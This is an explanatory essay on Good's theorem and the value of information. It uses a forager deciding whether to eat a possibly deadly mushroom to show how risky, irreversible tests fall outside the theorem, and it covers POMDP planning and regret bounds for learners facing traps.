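# The value of information when gathering evidence requires risky actions

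## What does Good's theorem say, and what does it assume?

The value of information to an agent is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that this difference is never negative when gathering the evidence does not itself lower the agent's utility. The result is known as Good's theorem, and it is the standard justification in decision theory for gathering evidence before choosing.

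Some evidence can be gathered only by taking a risk. A forager who finds an unfamiliar mushroom, and has no guidebook and nobody to ask, can find out whether it is poisonous by eating it, but she will be poisoned if it is. Good's theorem does not apply to such cases, where the act that would supply the evidence may itself be catastrophic or irreversible. To see why, we need to look at the theorem's short proof and its easily overlooked premises.

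### A bet on a horse

In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow explain the theorem with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. The bettor gains one dollar if Red Rum wins and loses one dollar if he does not. If she declines the bet, she neither gains nor loses. They leave the probabilities open, so suppose she gives Red Rum a 0.6 probability of winning.

That number measures how confident the bettor is. Philosophers call it a credence, and Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, pairs it with utility, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In the racehorse case, utility is money. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its payoffs in the possible states, each weighted by the probability of that state. Betting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20, or 20 cents, and not betting has an expected utility of zero.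 An agent who maximizes expected utility therefore bets.

Now a tipster offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. If he forecasts a win, she will give Red Rum a 0.8 probability of winning, and if he forecasts a loss, 0.4. These figures are consistent with her initial probability of 0.6, because half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4 is 0.6.

The 0.6 is her prior probability, which she holds before the evidence comes in. The 0.8 and the 0.4 are her possible posterior probabilities. She gets from prior to posterior by conditionalization, which means replacing each of her probabilities with the probability conditional on what she has learned. The probability of a win conditional on a favourable forecast is the probability of both (0.40) divided by the probability of a favourable forecast (0.50), which gives 0.8.

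| What happens | Probability | Bet at once | Never bet | Listen, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a win, Red Rum wins | 0.40 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Forecast of a win, Red Rum loses | 0.10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Forecast of a loss, Red Rum wins | 0.20 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast of a loss, Red Rum loses | 0.30 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |

After a favourable forecast, she bets and expects to gain 60 cents. After an unfavourable one, she would expect to lose 20 cents by betting, so she keeps her dollar. On average she gains 30 cents if she listens first and 20 cents if she bets at once, so the forecast is worth 10 cents.

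The tip may still leave her worse off. With probability 0.20, the tipster forecasts a loss, she stays out, and Red Rum wins. If she had ignored him, she would be a dollar richer. Good's theorem concerns only what she should expect before she hears the tip, given her own prior probabilities.

A tipster who was always right would let the bettor bet only when she would win, for an expectation of 60 cents. Perfect information is therefore worth 40 cents to her, and no tip can be worth more. Applied analysts routinely calculate this upper limit. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the formula used in medical decision-making, along with the rule for a study that has a fixed price, which is to subtract the price from the value of the information. By that rule, the bettor should pay the first tipster if he charges 5 cents but not if he charges 15.

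### Why looking first never lowers the expectation

Good's theorem extends the racehorse result to every finite choice of this form. Let *a* stand for an act on the agent's menu, *h* for a state of the world, *p* for a possible result of the observation, and u(a, h) for the utility of the act in that state. The agent who decides at once picks the single act with the highest expected utility, and her expectation is

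maxₐ Σₕ P(h) · u(a, h).

The agent who looks first will pick the best act in the light of whatever result she gets. Beforehand she must average over the results, so her expectation is

Σₚ P(p) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | p) · u(a, h).

The proof has three steps.

1. Multiply P(p) into the inner sum of the second expression. By the definition of conditional probability, P(p) times P(h | p) is P(h and p), the probability that both hold. Looking first is therefore worth Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and p) · u(a, h).

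2. Break the first expression up in the same way. Exactly one result will occur, so P(h) is the sum of P(h and p) over all the results. Deciding at once is therefore worth maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ P(h and p) · u(a, h). The two expressions now contain the same terms. They differ only in whether the agent takes the maximum before or after adding up the results.

3. Call the best single act a*. For each result, the act that is best given that result contributes at least as much as a* does, because a* is still on the menu and she could choose it again. Add these contributions over all the results, and the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums.

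In the racehorse case, betting on a forecast of a win contributes 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 to the expected value, and betting on a forecast of a loss contributes 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Not betting contributes nothing under either forecast. The sum of the maxima is therefore 0.30 + 0 = 0.30. The maximum of the sums is only 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, because someone who must choose one act for both forecasts can't bet when a win is forecast without also betting when a loss is.

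The argument depends on its third step, that the informed agent can still do whatever she would have done uninformed. A bettor who decides at once has two options, to bet or not. A bettor who can tie her act to the forecast has four plans: bet regardless (expected utility 0.20), never bet (0), bet only on a favourable forecast (0.30), or bet only on an unfavourable one (−0.10). The first two plans ignore the forecast and match the original options, and adding options to a set cannot make the best one worse. Ahmed and Salow regard this as the real platitude behind the theorem. It holds even if the agent learns nothing, since she could program a computer to place the bet according to some fact that she never finds out.

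The gain is zero exactly when some one act is best, or tied for best, after every result that might occur. Suppose the tipster is less reliable, and his forecasts would move the bettor's probability only to 0.65 or 0.55. She bets whatever he says, so listening is worth 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, the same as betting at once. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, claims a strict gain in slightly too many cases, namely whenever the set of best acts is not the same for every result. A counterexample is a tipster who would move her to 0.7 or 0.5. At 0.7 betting is the only best act, while at 0.5 betting and not betting are tied. The two sets differ, but betting is in both, so the tip adds no value.

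### Where the theorem came from

Good was answering a challenge that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had made ten years earlier. Torsell explains that, on one view, a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. A horse may then have one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to that fact and many more, and both are correct. The challenge was to explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. John Maynard Keynes had found a similar question "highly perplexing" in 1921. Good's practical answer was that an agent who maximizes expected utility expects to do at least as well by using the fuller evidence.

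Others had reached this answer before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left two manuscript pages that were eventually published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey considered how the expected utility of the best available act changes with the probability of some unknown proposition, and found that its graph is a curve that bends upwards. For Red Rum, the curve is flat at zero up to a probability of one half, because the bettor stays out, and then rises in a straight line to one dollar at certainty. The tip will change her probability from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4. The curve's height is $0.60 at 0.8 and zero at 0.4, an average of $0.30, compared with $0.20 at 0.6. On any curve that bends upwards, the average of the heights at different points is never below the height at the average of those points. Ramsey assumed that the agent could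 adjust her acts by small degrees, which makes the curve bend everywhere, and so he found that any relevant evidence brings a positive gain. If she has only a few acts to choose from, the curve has straight stretches, and she gains nothing from evidence that only moves her probability within one of them.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson seems to have published the first version of the theorem in 1931, when she asked in the journal *Mind* why we prefer probabilities relative to many data. She compared two people who make the same series of bets, one of whom has a closer description of each case. Torsell illustrates this with coins drawn from a bag. One bettor knows only that the coins land heads half the time on average. The other sees before each toss whether the coin is red, which means it lands heads eight times in ten, or blue, which means it lands heads three times in ten, and can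 match each bet to the coin. L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which supplied the decision theory Good used.

Graves (1989) separates the question of whether an agent should ignore evidence she already has from the question of whether she should acquire new evidence. Good treated the first as a case of the second because he counted consulting one's own records as an observation. The danger lies in acquiring new evidence, since an agent can't be poisoned by remembering what she already knows about a mushroom.

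### What the proof takes for granted

The algebra leaves several conditions unstated. Skyrms makes some of them explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Ahmed and Salow add others. Five of these conditions matter here.

1. The evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow rule out every cost: money, time, and opportunities lost while looking. The condition is stricter than it seems, because pieces of evidence that are free one at a time need not be free as a policy. Skyrms imagines an agent who can always get one more free piece of information and can always put off her decision a little longer. If she takes every piece, she never acts at all.

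2. The old menu of acts survives the looking. Skyrms takes his illustration from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and when Abbott asks whether he is certain that it is dry, Costello answers that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. He has excellent evidence about the match and no longer has a match.

3. Looking does not affect the states on which the success of the acts depends. It may change what the agent believes about those states, and that is its purpose. The tip must leave Red Rum's chances where they were. If the tipster's visit to the stables unsettles the horse, the proof no longer holds, because the same symbol *h* would have to carry one probability in the first expression and another in the second.

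4. The evidence answers a well-defined question. The possible results must exclude one another and between them cover every case, and the agent must learn exactly which of them holds. Graves has shown that some of this can give way. An observation may make a proposition more probable without making it certain, as when someone sees a piece of cloth in poor light and becomes fairly sure that it is green, and the theorem survives as long as the shift in her probabilities obeys certain rules.

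5. The agent conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility, and she knows beforehand that she will. Skyrms offers a prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever the experiment reveals. He adds a compulsive loser, who updates her beliefs correctly and then picks the worst act. Neither has any reason to welcome evidence.

Evidence that meets the first three conditions is free in the full sense, because gathering it does not itself make the agent worse off, removes no options and does not affect what the later decision depends on. The last two conditions concern the form of the evidence and the agent's rationality.

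### Failures that have nothing to do with danger

Philosophers and economists have found cases in which gathering evidence before deciding seems to be a bad idea, even though gathering it harms nobody. In most of these cases, at least one of the last two conditions fails.

Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand and sixty unlabelled positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she is two-thirds confident that the hand is at an even position, and she would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Wherever the hand is, she favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?" in the same way, so she always loses the bet. The things she might learn overlap, so they are not the answers to any one question.

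Good's theorem can also fail for people with certain attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. This pair of preferences, known as the Allais paradox, violates expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow show that a person who has both preferences should turn down a free hint about the draw in at least one of the two choices, because the hint could lead her to choose an option that she now rejects. They compare her to a government that chooses the best tax regime for each State separately and so undermines equality across the country, which it also cares about. Whether such preferences are rational is disputed, and Ahmed and Salow do not take a side.

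The theorem also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each state. Bradley and Steele (2016) prove in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, who have a range of probabilities for a state. They think a decision rule that permits such an agent to avoid free evidence is better than one that requires her to.

Skyrms adds that the theorem can also fail under evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is a sign of. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if he foresaw that the agent would take it alone. An evidential agent will refuse a free peek into the box, because she knows that after peeking she will take both prizes whatever she sees, and taking both is a sign that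 the box is empty. Skyrms finds that the theorem holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about.

Finally, the way other people respond when someone acquires information can reduce welfare, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 (cited in London and Mohseni, 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). For example, a bookmaker who sees the bettor talking to the tipster may shorten the odds before she places her bet.

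### Where a dangerous test falls

The forager has none of these difficulties. Her question is clear and has two possible answers, poisonous or not. She can be a perfect Bayesian with a precise probability for each answer and no special aversion to risk, and no bookmaker is watching her. But her evidence isn't free. Eating the mushroom may harm her badly, and if it kills her, she loses every option she had, including leaving mushrooms alone.

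In the proof, this blocks the third step, which compared the best act given each result with a*, the act the agent would have chosen without looking. That step assumed a* was still available. If a* was to walk past the mushroom and eat bread, a forager who has eaten the mushroom and died can no longer do it. The informed agent's plans no longer include all the uninformed agent's options, so the best of those plans may be worse than a*.

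A dangerous test therefore does not refute Good's theorem. The theorem applies only when evidence is free, so it does not show that a rational agent must run such a test. Nor does its failure to apply show that the test is a mistake, since knowing that a mushroom is safe might be worth a good deal to someone who will pass that way every day for years. Subtracting a fixed amount, as one would for a tipster's fee, will not settle the matter either, because the forager is seriously harmed only if the mushroom is poisonous, and she is unsure how probable that is.

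## What changes when the only way to look is to take the risk?

Suppose the forager lives on bread, which gives her a reward of 0.5 a day and always will. The mushrooms beside the path would give her 0.6 a day if they are safe. If they are deadly, the first one she eats will kill her, and her reward will be 0 from that day on. She thinks the probability that they are deadly is 0.3, and she can find out only by eating one.

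Eating bread is her status quo act, a familiar act that has a known payoff and reveals nothing about the mushrooms. Eating a mushroom is a risky test, because it would show whether the danger is real but would cause the harm if it is. The hypothesis that the mushrooms are deadly is a disaster warning, and p is its probability. Let s be the daily reward of the status quo act (0.5), b the daily reward of the untried act if it is safe (0.6), and h the daily reward after the harm (0). Death is an example of a trap, a state with poor payoffs that the agent can never leave.

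### Rewards that go on for ever

To compare the two acts, the forager needs a single number for each endless series of rewards. The usual method gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t days from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A more patient agent has a γ closer to 1. A constant reward of r a day then adds up to r/(1 − γ), so the bread adds up to 50 at γ = 0.99. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, treats 1/(1 − γ) as a rough planning horizon, which here is 100 days.

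Multiplying each total by (1 − γ) gives its normalised value. On this scale a constant reward of r for ever is worth r, and at γ = 0.99 any one day's reward counts for at most 1% of the whole. Bread for ever is worth 0.5. If the forager tries a mushroom and it is safe, she will eat mushrooms every day afterwards, which is worth 0.6. If it is deadly, she gets 0. The risky test is therefore worth

(1 − p)b + ph = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42.

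That is 0.08 less than bread, so she should leave the mushrooms alone.

### The report and its price

Suppose a botanist does come by and offers to identify the mushrooms for free. If he says they are safe, the forager will switch to them and gain 0.1 a day. If he says they are deadly, she will stay with bread, as she would have done anyway. His report is worth (1 − p)(b − s) = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to her.

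Eating a mushroom would give her the same report, but with probability p it would also cost her the difference between a life on bread and no life at all. That expected harm is p(s − h) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The net value of the risky test, compared with the status quo act, is

(1 − p)(b − s) − p(s − h) = 0.07 − 0.15 = −0.08.

Unlike a tipster's fee, the expected harm rises with p. A higher p also makes the good report less likely, which lowers the value of the test. At p = 0.1, the report is worth 0.09 and the expected harm is 0.05, so the forager should eat. At p = 0.5, the report is worth only 0.05 and the expected harm is 0.25, so the forager should not.

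Somewhere in between, the two acts are equally good. Setting (1 − p)(b − s) equal to p(s − h) and solving for p gives the break-even probability,

p* = (b − s)/(b − h) = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) derive the same threshold for diagnosis in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a 1991 conference paper. In medical terms, let C be what a healthy patient loses from treatment and B what a sick patient gains from it. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds C/(C + B). The forager's "treatment" is to stick to bread. She loses 0.1 by doing so if the mushrooms are safe and gains 0.5 if they are deadly, so her threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), which is again 1/6.

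Only the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain matters. The forager could lose five times what she could gain, so she needs odds of better than five to one that the mushrooms are safe. If safe mushrooms yielded 1.0 a day instead of 0.6, the possible gain would equal the possible loss, and she should eat at any p below one half.

### A mistake that lasts a day

Now change one fact. The bad mushrooms make her ill for a day and do no lasting damage. She gets 0 on the day she eats one, and the next morning she can go back to bread. The good result is worth exactly what it was before, because a safe mushroom still means 0.6 a day for ever. The harm has shrunk to a single day's reward, which on the normalised scale is p(1 − γ)(s − h). With h = 0, the break-even probability becomes

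p* = (b − s)/(b − γs).

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.1/0.105, or about 0.95, so she should try a mushroom even if she is 90% sure it will make her ill.

| Discount factor | Weight of the first day | Break-even probability, ill for a day | Break-even probability, deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.17 |

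As patience increases, a day of illness matters less beside the endless series of better meals that might follow, so enough patience justifies almost any recoverable test. Patience doesn't help justify an irreversible test, because the harm lasts as long as the benefit. Giving more weight to the future then increases both, and γ drops out of the formula. The argument that "we have a long future ahead of us, so it is worth finding out" is therefore sound for a mushroom that might cause a day of illness, but not for one that might cause permanent harm.

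Many harms last longer than a day but are not permanent. If the illness lasts n days, the expected harm is p(1 − γⁿ)(s − h). With γ = 0.99, the break-even probability is 0.68 for a ten-day illness and 0.24 for a hundred-day illness. A forager who thinks the probability of illness is 0.3 should try the mushroom if the illness would last 62 days or fewer, and refuse it otherwise. For an agent with a planning horizon of 100 days, a harm that lasts several hundred days is practically permanent.

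### Nothing left to decide

Evidence is valuable when it changes what someone does. A bad result from an irreversible test can't change anything, because by then no alternatives are left.

The effect is easiest to see below the break-even probability. At p = 0.1, a forager without evidence will eat the mushrooms, with an expected value of 0.54. A free report from the botanist would raise this to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. The whole gain of 0.05 comes from the one case in ten where the mushrooms would have killed her and the report leads her to eat bread instead. Eating a mushroom would also reveal that they are deadly, but too late for her to switch to bread.

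A good result doesn't help the forager choose either. Suppose that at p = 0.3 she resolves to eat mushrooms every day, whatever happens. This plan yields 0.6 if they are safe and 0 if they are deadly, so its expected value is 0.42, the same as testing first and then choosing. If the first mushroom is safe, she keeps eating them, as she had already resolved to do. If it is deadly, she makes no further choices. The irreversible test is therefore a bet on the mushrooms, and observing the result adds no value.

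Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, distinguishes performing an experiment from learning its result. Good's theorem supports learning the result of an experiment that will be performed anyway. Recommending the experiment itself requires the further premise that performing it and learning nothing would not change the value of any available bet. Pruss offers this premise as a condition under which the theorem extends from observations to experiments.

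This scheme gives very different results for the two kinds of mushroom. If the forager ate the one that causes a day's illness and somehow learned nothing, she would go back to bread the next day. With p = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, she would lose an expected 0.08 on a day that carries 1% of the weight, or 0.0008 overall. Learning the result adds 0.0693, since from the second day onwards she can choose as well as if the botanist had told her. The recoverable test is therefore worth 0.0685 on balance. With the deadly mushroom, performing the test lowers the value by 0.08 and learning the result adds nothing.

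Pruss worries that some experiments may be impossible to perform without learning the result, in which case his argument's intermediate case doesn't exist. Eating a mushroom that might be deadly seems to be one of them, since a forager who wakes up alive can't avoid learning that she survived. But a plan fixed in advance can replace the intermediate case here, because she can decide before eating that surviving won't affect her later choices.

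### Harm, lost options and a changed world

Gathering evidence can break the premises of Good's theorem by hurting the agent directly, taking away her options, or changing the world she is asking about. The deadly mushroom does the first two. Of its expected harm of 0.15, only 0.0015 is direct harm on the day of the test, which is all that the milder mushroom inflicts. The other 0.1485 is the value of the bread she won't be alive to eat on later days.

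Gathering evidence can remove an option without hurting anyone. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel because she would enjoy the suspense of not knowing who the villain is, whoever it is. If she first read a plot summary, she would find out and then prefer the biography. She could still read either book, but she would have lost the option she wanted, which was to read the novel without knowing the villain.

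In the third kind of failure, checking changes the fact being checked. In an example from Pruss, someone can bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in it, and can check by starting the engine, which burns petrol, and reading the gauge. If the tank holds 10.01 gallons and the engine burns 0.02, the check turns a winning bet into a losing one. A single probability p can't describe this case. The agent needs one probability that the tank holds enough petrol if she checks and another if she doesn't, and the split into report and harm no longer works as it stands. The forager doesn't have this problem, because eating a mushroom doesn't change whether it is poisonous.

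A robot that fails inside a burning building or damaged nuclear plant loses the option of making the observations it had planned for later. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, simulated such robots on a grid of 225 cells, some of which held hidden hazards. In their illustrative run, a planner that considered only information chose a path with eight planned observations, and the robot failed after making one. A planner that also weighed the risk chose a less informative path, and the robot made all eight of its planned observations.

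The contrast is milder when averaged over many runs. The planner that sought only information lost about 15 robots to hazards in 40 deployments. Adding a simple penalty for risk cut losses to 8 and reduced the information gathered by only 7%. A much stricter rule, forbidding any path with more than a 35% chance of failure, cut losses to about one robot, but the planner gathered only a fifth as much information.

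The reckless planner still learned the most overall. This doesn't contradict the illustration, because whenever a robot failed, the next deployment started afresh from the base. A failure ended only that trip, so it was more like the day's illness than the deadly mushroom. With only one robot, the first failure would have ended the exploration.

### Planning with beliefs

When the forager refuses the mushroom, she has already taken into account how useful the information would be. A planner who treats her own beliefs as part of her situation counts that usefulness automatically.

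The method is to ask what each act would do to her reward today and to her beliefs tomorrow. Let β stand for her current beliefs, a for an act, R(β, a) for the expected reward today, o for a possible observation, and β′ for the beliefs she would reach by conditionalizing on it. The value of being in belief state β, on the normalised scale, satisfies the Bellman equation

V(β) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) R(β, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | β, a) V(β′) ].

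The first term is today's reward. The second is the value of tomorrow's problem, averaged over everything she might observe before then. This is the equation for a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a sequential decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the equation for pairs of a physical state and a belief. This suits the forager's problem, which depends on both whether she is alive and what she believes about mushrooms. Realistic problems have so many possible beliefs that an exact solution is intractable.

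The forager's problem is small enough to solve by hand. While she is alive and has not yet tried a mushroom, her belief is just the number p. Bread teaches her nothing, so tomorrow she will face the same problem with the same p. A mushroom leads either to a life worth b or to the trap, worth h. Her equation is

V(p) = max { (1 − γ)s + γV(p), (1 − γ)[(1 − p)b + ph] + γ[(1 − p)b + ph] }.

If bread is best, then V(p) = (1 − γ)s + γV(p), which gives V(p) = s. The mushroom term simplifies to (1 − p)b + ph. So V(p) is the larger of s and (1 − p)b + ph. At p = 0.3, these are 0.5 and 0.42, so V(p) = 0.5.

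The 0.42 already includes the value of learning that mushrooms are safe. It enters through the second term, where she has a 0.7 probability of starting tomorrow with a problem worth 0.6 instead of 0.5. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an optimal Bayesian policy chooses actions for both their reward and the information they provide. The forager's policy does this too, but the harm outweighs the value of the information.

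Wei defines the value of information as the difference between what the optimal planner can expect and what a planner can expect if she plans as if no future observation would ever change her beliefs. He proves that this value is never negative. For the mushroom that causes a day's illness, the second planner always eats bread and gets 0.5, while the optimal planner tests the mushroom and expects 0.5685. For the deadly mushroom, both planners always eat bread, so the value of information is zero. Wei's result is consistent with a test worth −0.08, because both planners are free to leave the mushrooms alone.

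Some designers of artificial agents add a separate bonus for gaining information. Agents built on active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, have one in their objective. Wei shows that such a bonus can partly make up for planning that ignores future observations. He warns that if an agent already accounts for them, the bonus may distract it from the task.

A bonus for gaining information could lead an agent to take a deadly test. Uncertainty is often measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has 0.69 of them. At p = 0.3, eating a mushroom would remove 0.61 nats of uncertainty, so an agent that credited itself with more than about 0.13 of normalised value per nat would eat it. The bonus would grow as p rose to one half, where uncertainty is greatest, even though the test is worth −0.20 there. The robot planners of Srivastava and colleagues also need an exchange rate between information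 and risk, and the paper prescribes no universal one. The Bellman equation needs no such rate, because it values information only by the rewards that information leads to.

The best choice depends on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes an agent's optimal actions as the best course "with respect to its prior belief". A forager who wrongly puts p at 0.1 will eat, expecting 0.54. If three in ten mushrooms of that kind are deadly, people who reason as she does will average 0.42, less than they would get from bread. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports simulations of a similar choice, a "trap bandit", in which one high-reward option may lead to catastrophe. Bayesian agents that started out badly overconfident about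 safety repeatedly chose the trapped option and had high rates of catastrophe.

An error in the other direction keeps the agent eating bread when the mushrooms are safe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that the value of information is often too weak to overcome an agent's belief that departing from its policy would be catastrophic. Even if the forager could be certain of a good report, it would be worth only 0.1 to her, and the expected harm exceeds that whenever p is above one fifth.

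### A free signal still never hurts

Suppose the forager can smell the mushrooms from the path. Nine in ten safe ones smell sweet, and so do two in ten deadly ones. Smelling them involves no effort or risk and does not affect whether they are safe.

At p = 0.3, the probability of a sweet smell is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. After a sweet smell, the probability that the mushrooms are deadly falls to 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09. That is below the break-even probability of 1/6, so she eats them. After any other smell, the probability rises to about 0.77, and she eats bread instead. Her expectation is 0.63 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.533, which is 0.033 more than bread alone. The smell is worth about half as much as the botanist's report.

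By using this free signal, she takes on a 6% chance of death that she would otherwise have avoided. A free signal can both raise a cautious agent's expected value and lead her to take more risk. A smell too unreliable to bring p below 1/6 would be worth nothing to her, like the less reliable tipster's forecasts.

The forager's value V(p) falls in a straight line from 0.6 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 1/6, then stays flat. Like the curve Ramsey drew, it is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. A free signal spreads her belief over several points whose average is still 0.3, and because the curve is convex, this can't lower her average value.

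The best achievable expected value is still a convex function of the agent's beliefs when a problem contains traps, however many steps it has. If a plan is fixed in advance, including what to do after each observation, its expected value changes linearly with the probabilities. The agent picks the best plan at each belief, and the highest of a set of straight lines always forms a convex curve. *Convex Is Back* (2025) builds a learning method on this property of POMDPs. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) proves it even for problems where the quantity of interest is the highest achievable probability of ending up in a bad state.

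Adding noise to a sensor's readings also never improves the expected result of acting well. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) compares a sensor with one that gives the same readings with noise added. Each belief the noisy sensor could produce is an average of beliefs the clear one could produce, so the same argument about curves applies.

Eating the mushroom has the same effect on the forager's belief as the botanist's report. Either way, she has a 0.7 probability of becoming certain that the mushroom is safe and a 0.3 probability of becoming certain that it is dangerous. After a bad report, she is at p = 1 but still has bread available, so her situation is worth 0.5. After eating a deadly mushroom, her situation is worth 0, which is not a point on the curve. The average value is therefore 0.57 if she gets the report and 0.42 if she eats the mushroom.

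## Can any learner be guaranteed to do well when some mistakes are permanent?

The forager's decision to leave the mushrooms alone depends on how likely she thinks they are to be deadly, and she may be wrong. A better method of learning would work whatever the truth is, so that a poor first guess does no lasting damage. Researchers have found such methods for many problems in which mistakes can be undone. No method can guarantee this when a mistake can be permanent, as the forager's case proves.

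### The best worst case

To judge a method without relying on anyone's prior, learning theorists measure its regret, which is how much less the learner earns than some benchmark. The benchmark here is the best policy (a complete rule for what to do after any history) for someone who knows from the start which environment she is in. If the mushrooms are safe, she eats them every day and gets 0.6. If they are deadly, she eats bread and gets 0.5.

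Suppose the forager eats a mushroom on the first day with probability q, and otherwise eats only bread forever. If the mushrooms are safe, she loses 0.1 by abstaining, so her regret is 0.1(1 − q). If they are deadly, she loses 0.5 by eating one, so her regret is 0.5q.

| Plan | Regret if safe | Regret if deadly | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat today (q = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a fair coin (q = 1/2) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
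| Never eat (q = 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Eat with probability 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A higher q lowers the regret in the safe environment and raises it in the deadly one. The worst-case regret is therefore smallest when the two are equal, at q = 1/6, where it is still 0.083.

Waiting doesn't help, because she learns nothing about the mushrooms by eating bread. If she puts off her first mushroom for T days, the same formulas hold with γ^T in place of q. At γ = 0.99, eating the first mushroom after 178 days gives a regret of about 0.083 in either environment. A more patient forager, with γ = 0.999, would have to wait about 1,791 days for the same regret. No mixture of waiting and tossing coins brings the regret below 0.083 in both environments.

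Without discounting, that is a loss of 83 over 1,000 days and 833 over 10,000. Regret that grows in proportion to time is called linear. With the mushroom that causes a day's illness, a forager who tries one today loses at most 0.5 in total, which is 0.0005 a day over 1,000 days and less over a longer life. Her regret is sublinear, meaning that her average loss per day approaches zero as the number of days grows. Sublinear regret is the usual formal criterion for saying that a learner learns its environment.

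Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the learner has entered it. Her example has two actions. In one environment, the first action gives a reward of 1 each time, and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. The learner has no action it knows to be safe, and its first move may trap it permanently. Its best strategy is to choose at random with equal probability, which gives a worst-case expected regret of one half per step. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair and concludes that the general problem of learning by trial and error is not learnable, because no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in all environments.

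The difficulty remains when regret is averaged over a prior. A learner's Bayesian regret is her regret in each environment weighted by its prior probability, and a prior is learnable if some algorithm brings this average to zero as γ approaches 1. At p = 0.3, never eating has a Bayesian regret of 0.07, which is also the value of the botanist's report. Eating at once has a Bayesian regret of 0.15, the expected harm of the test. No algorithm can do better than 0.07 at any γ, so the forager's prior is unlearnable.

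The best policy's Bayesian regret always equals the value of a free and fully reliable report, because both are the gap between what the agent can expect now and what she could expect if someone told her the truth at the start. When a prior is learnable, the report is worth almost nothing to a very patient agent, since she can discover the truth herself with negligible loss. A prior that contains traps is in general unlearnable, and the report then has substantial value even to a patient agent. Some priors with traps are still learnable. For example, if the forager could smell the mushrooms each day, and each smell were an independent clue, she could become nearly certain about them while living on bread.

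### Environments without traps

According to Kosoy, most guarantees in the field avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, as a chessboard does after each game. Others calculate the regret for each episode by taking any earlier damage as given, so a forager who died in the first episode would have no regret in the second. Kosoy objects that neither approach suits a spacecraft or a surgical patient when simulation is too crude to train on. Algorithms built for sublinear regret in broad classes of environments explore at random, and she points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

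The other way is to assume that the environment has no traps. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The environment is usually also assumed to be a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, and that state and her action together determine the probabilities of what comes next.

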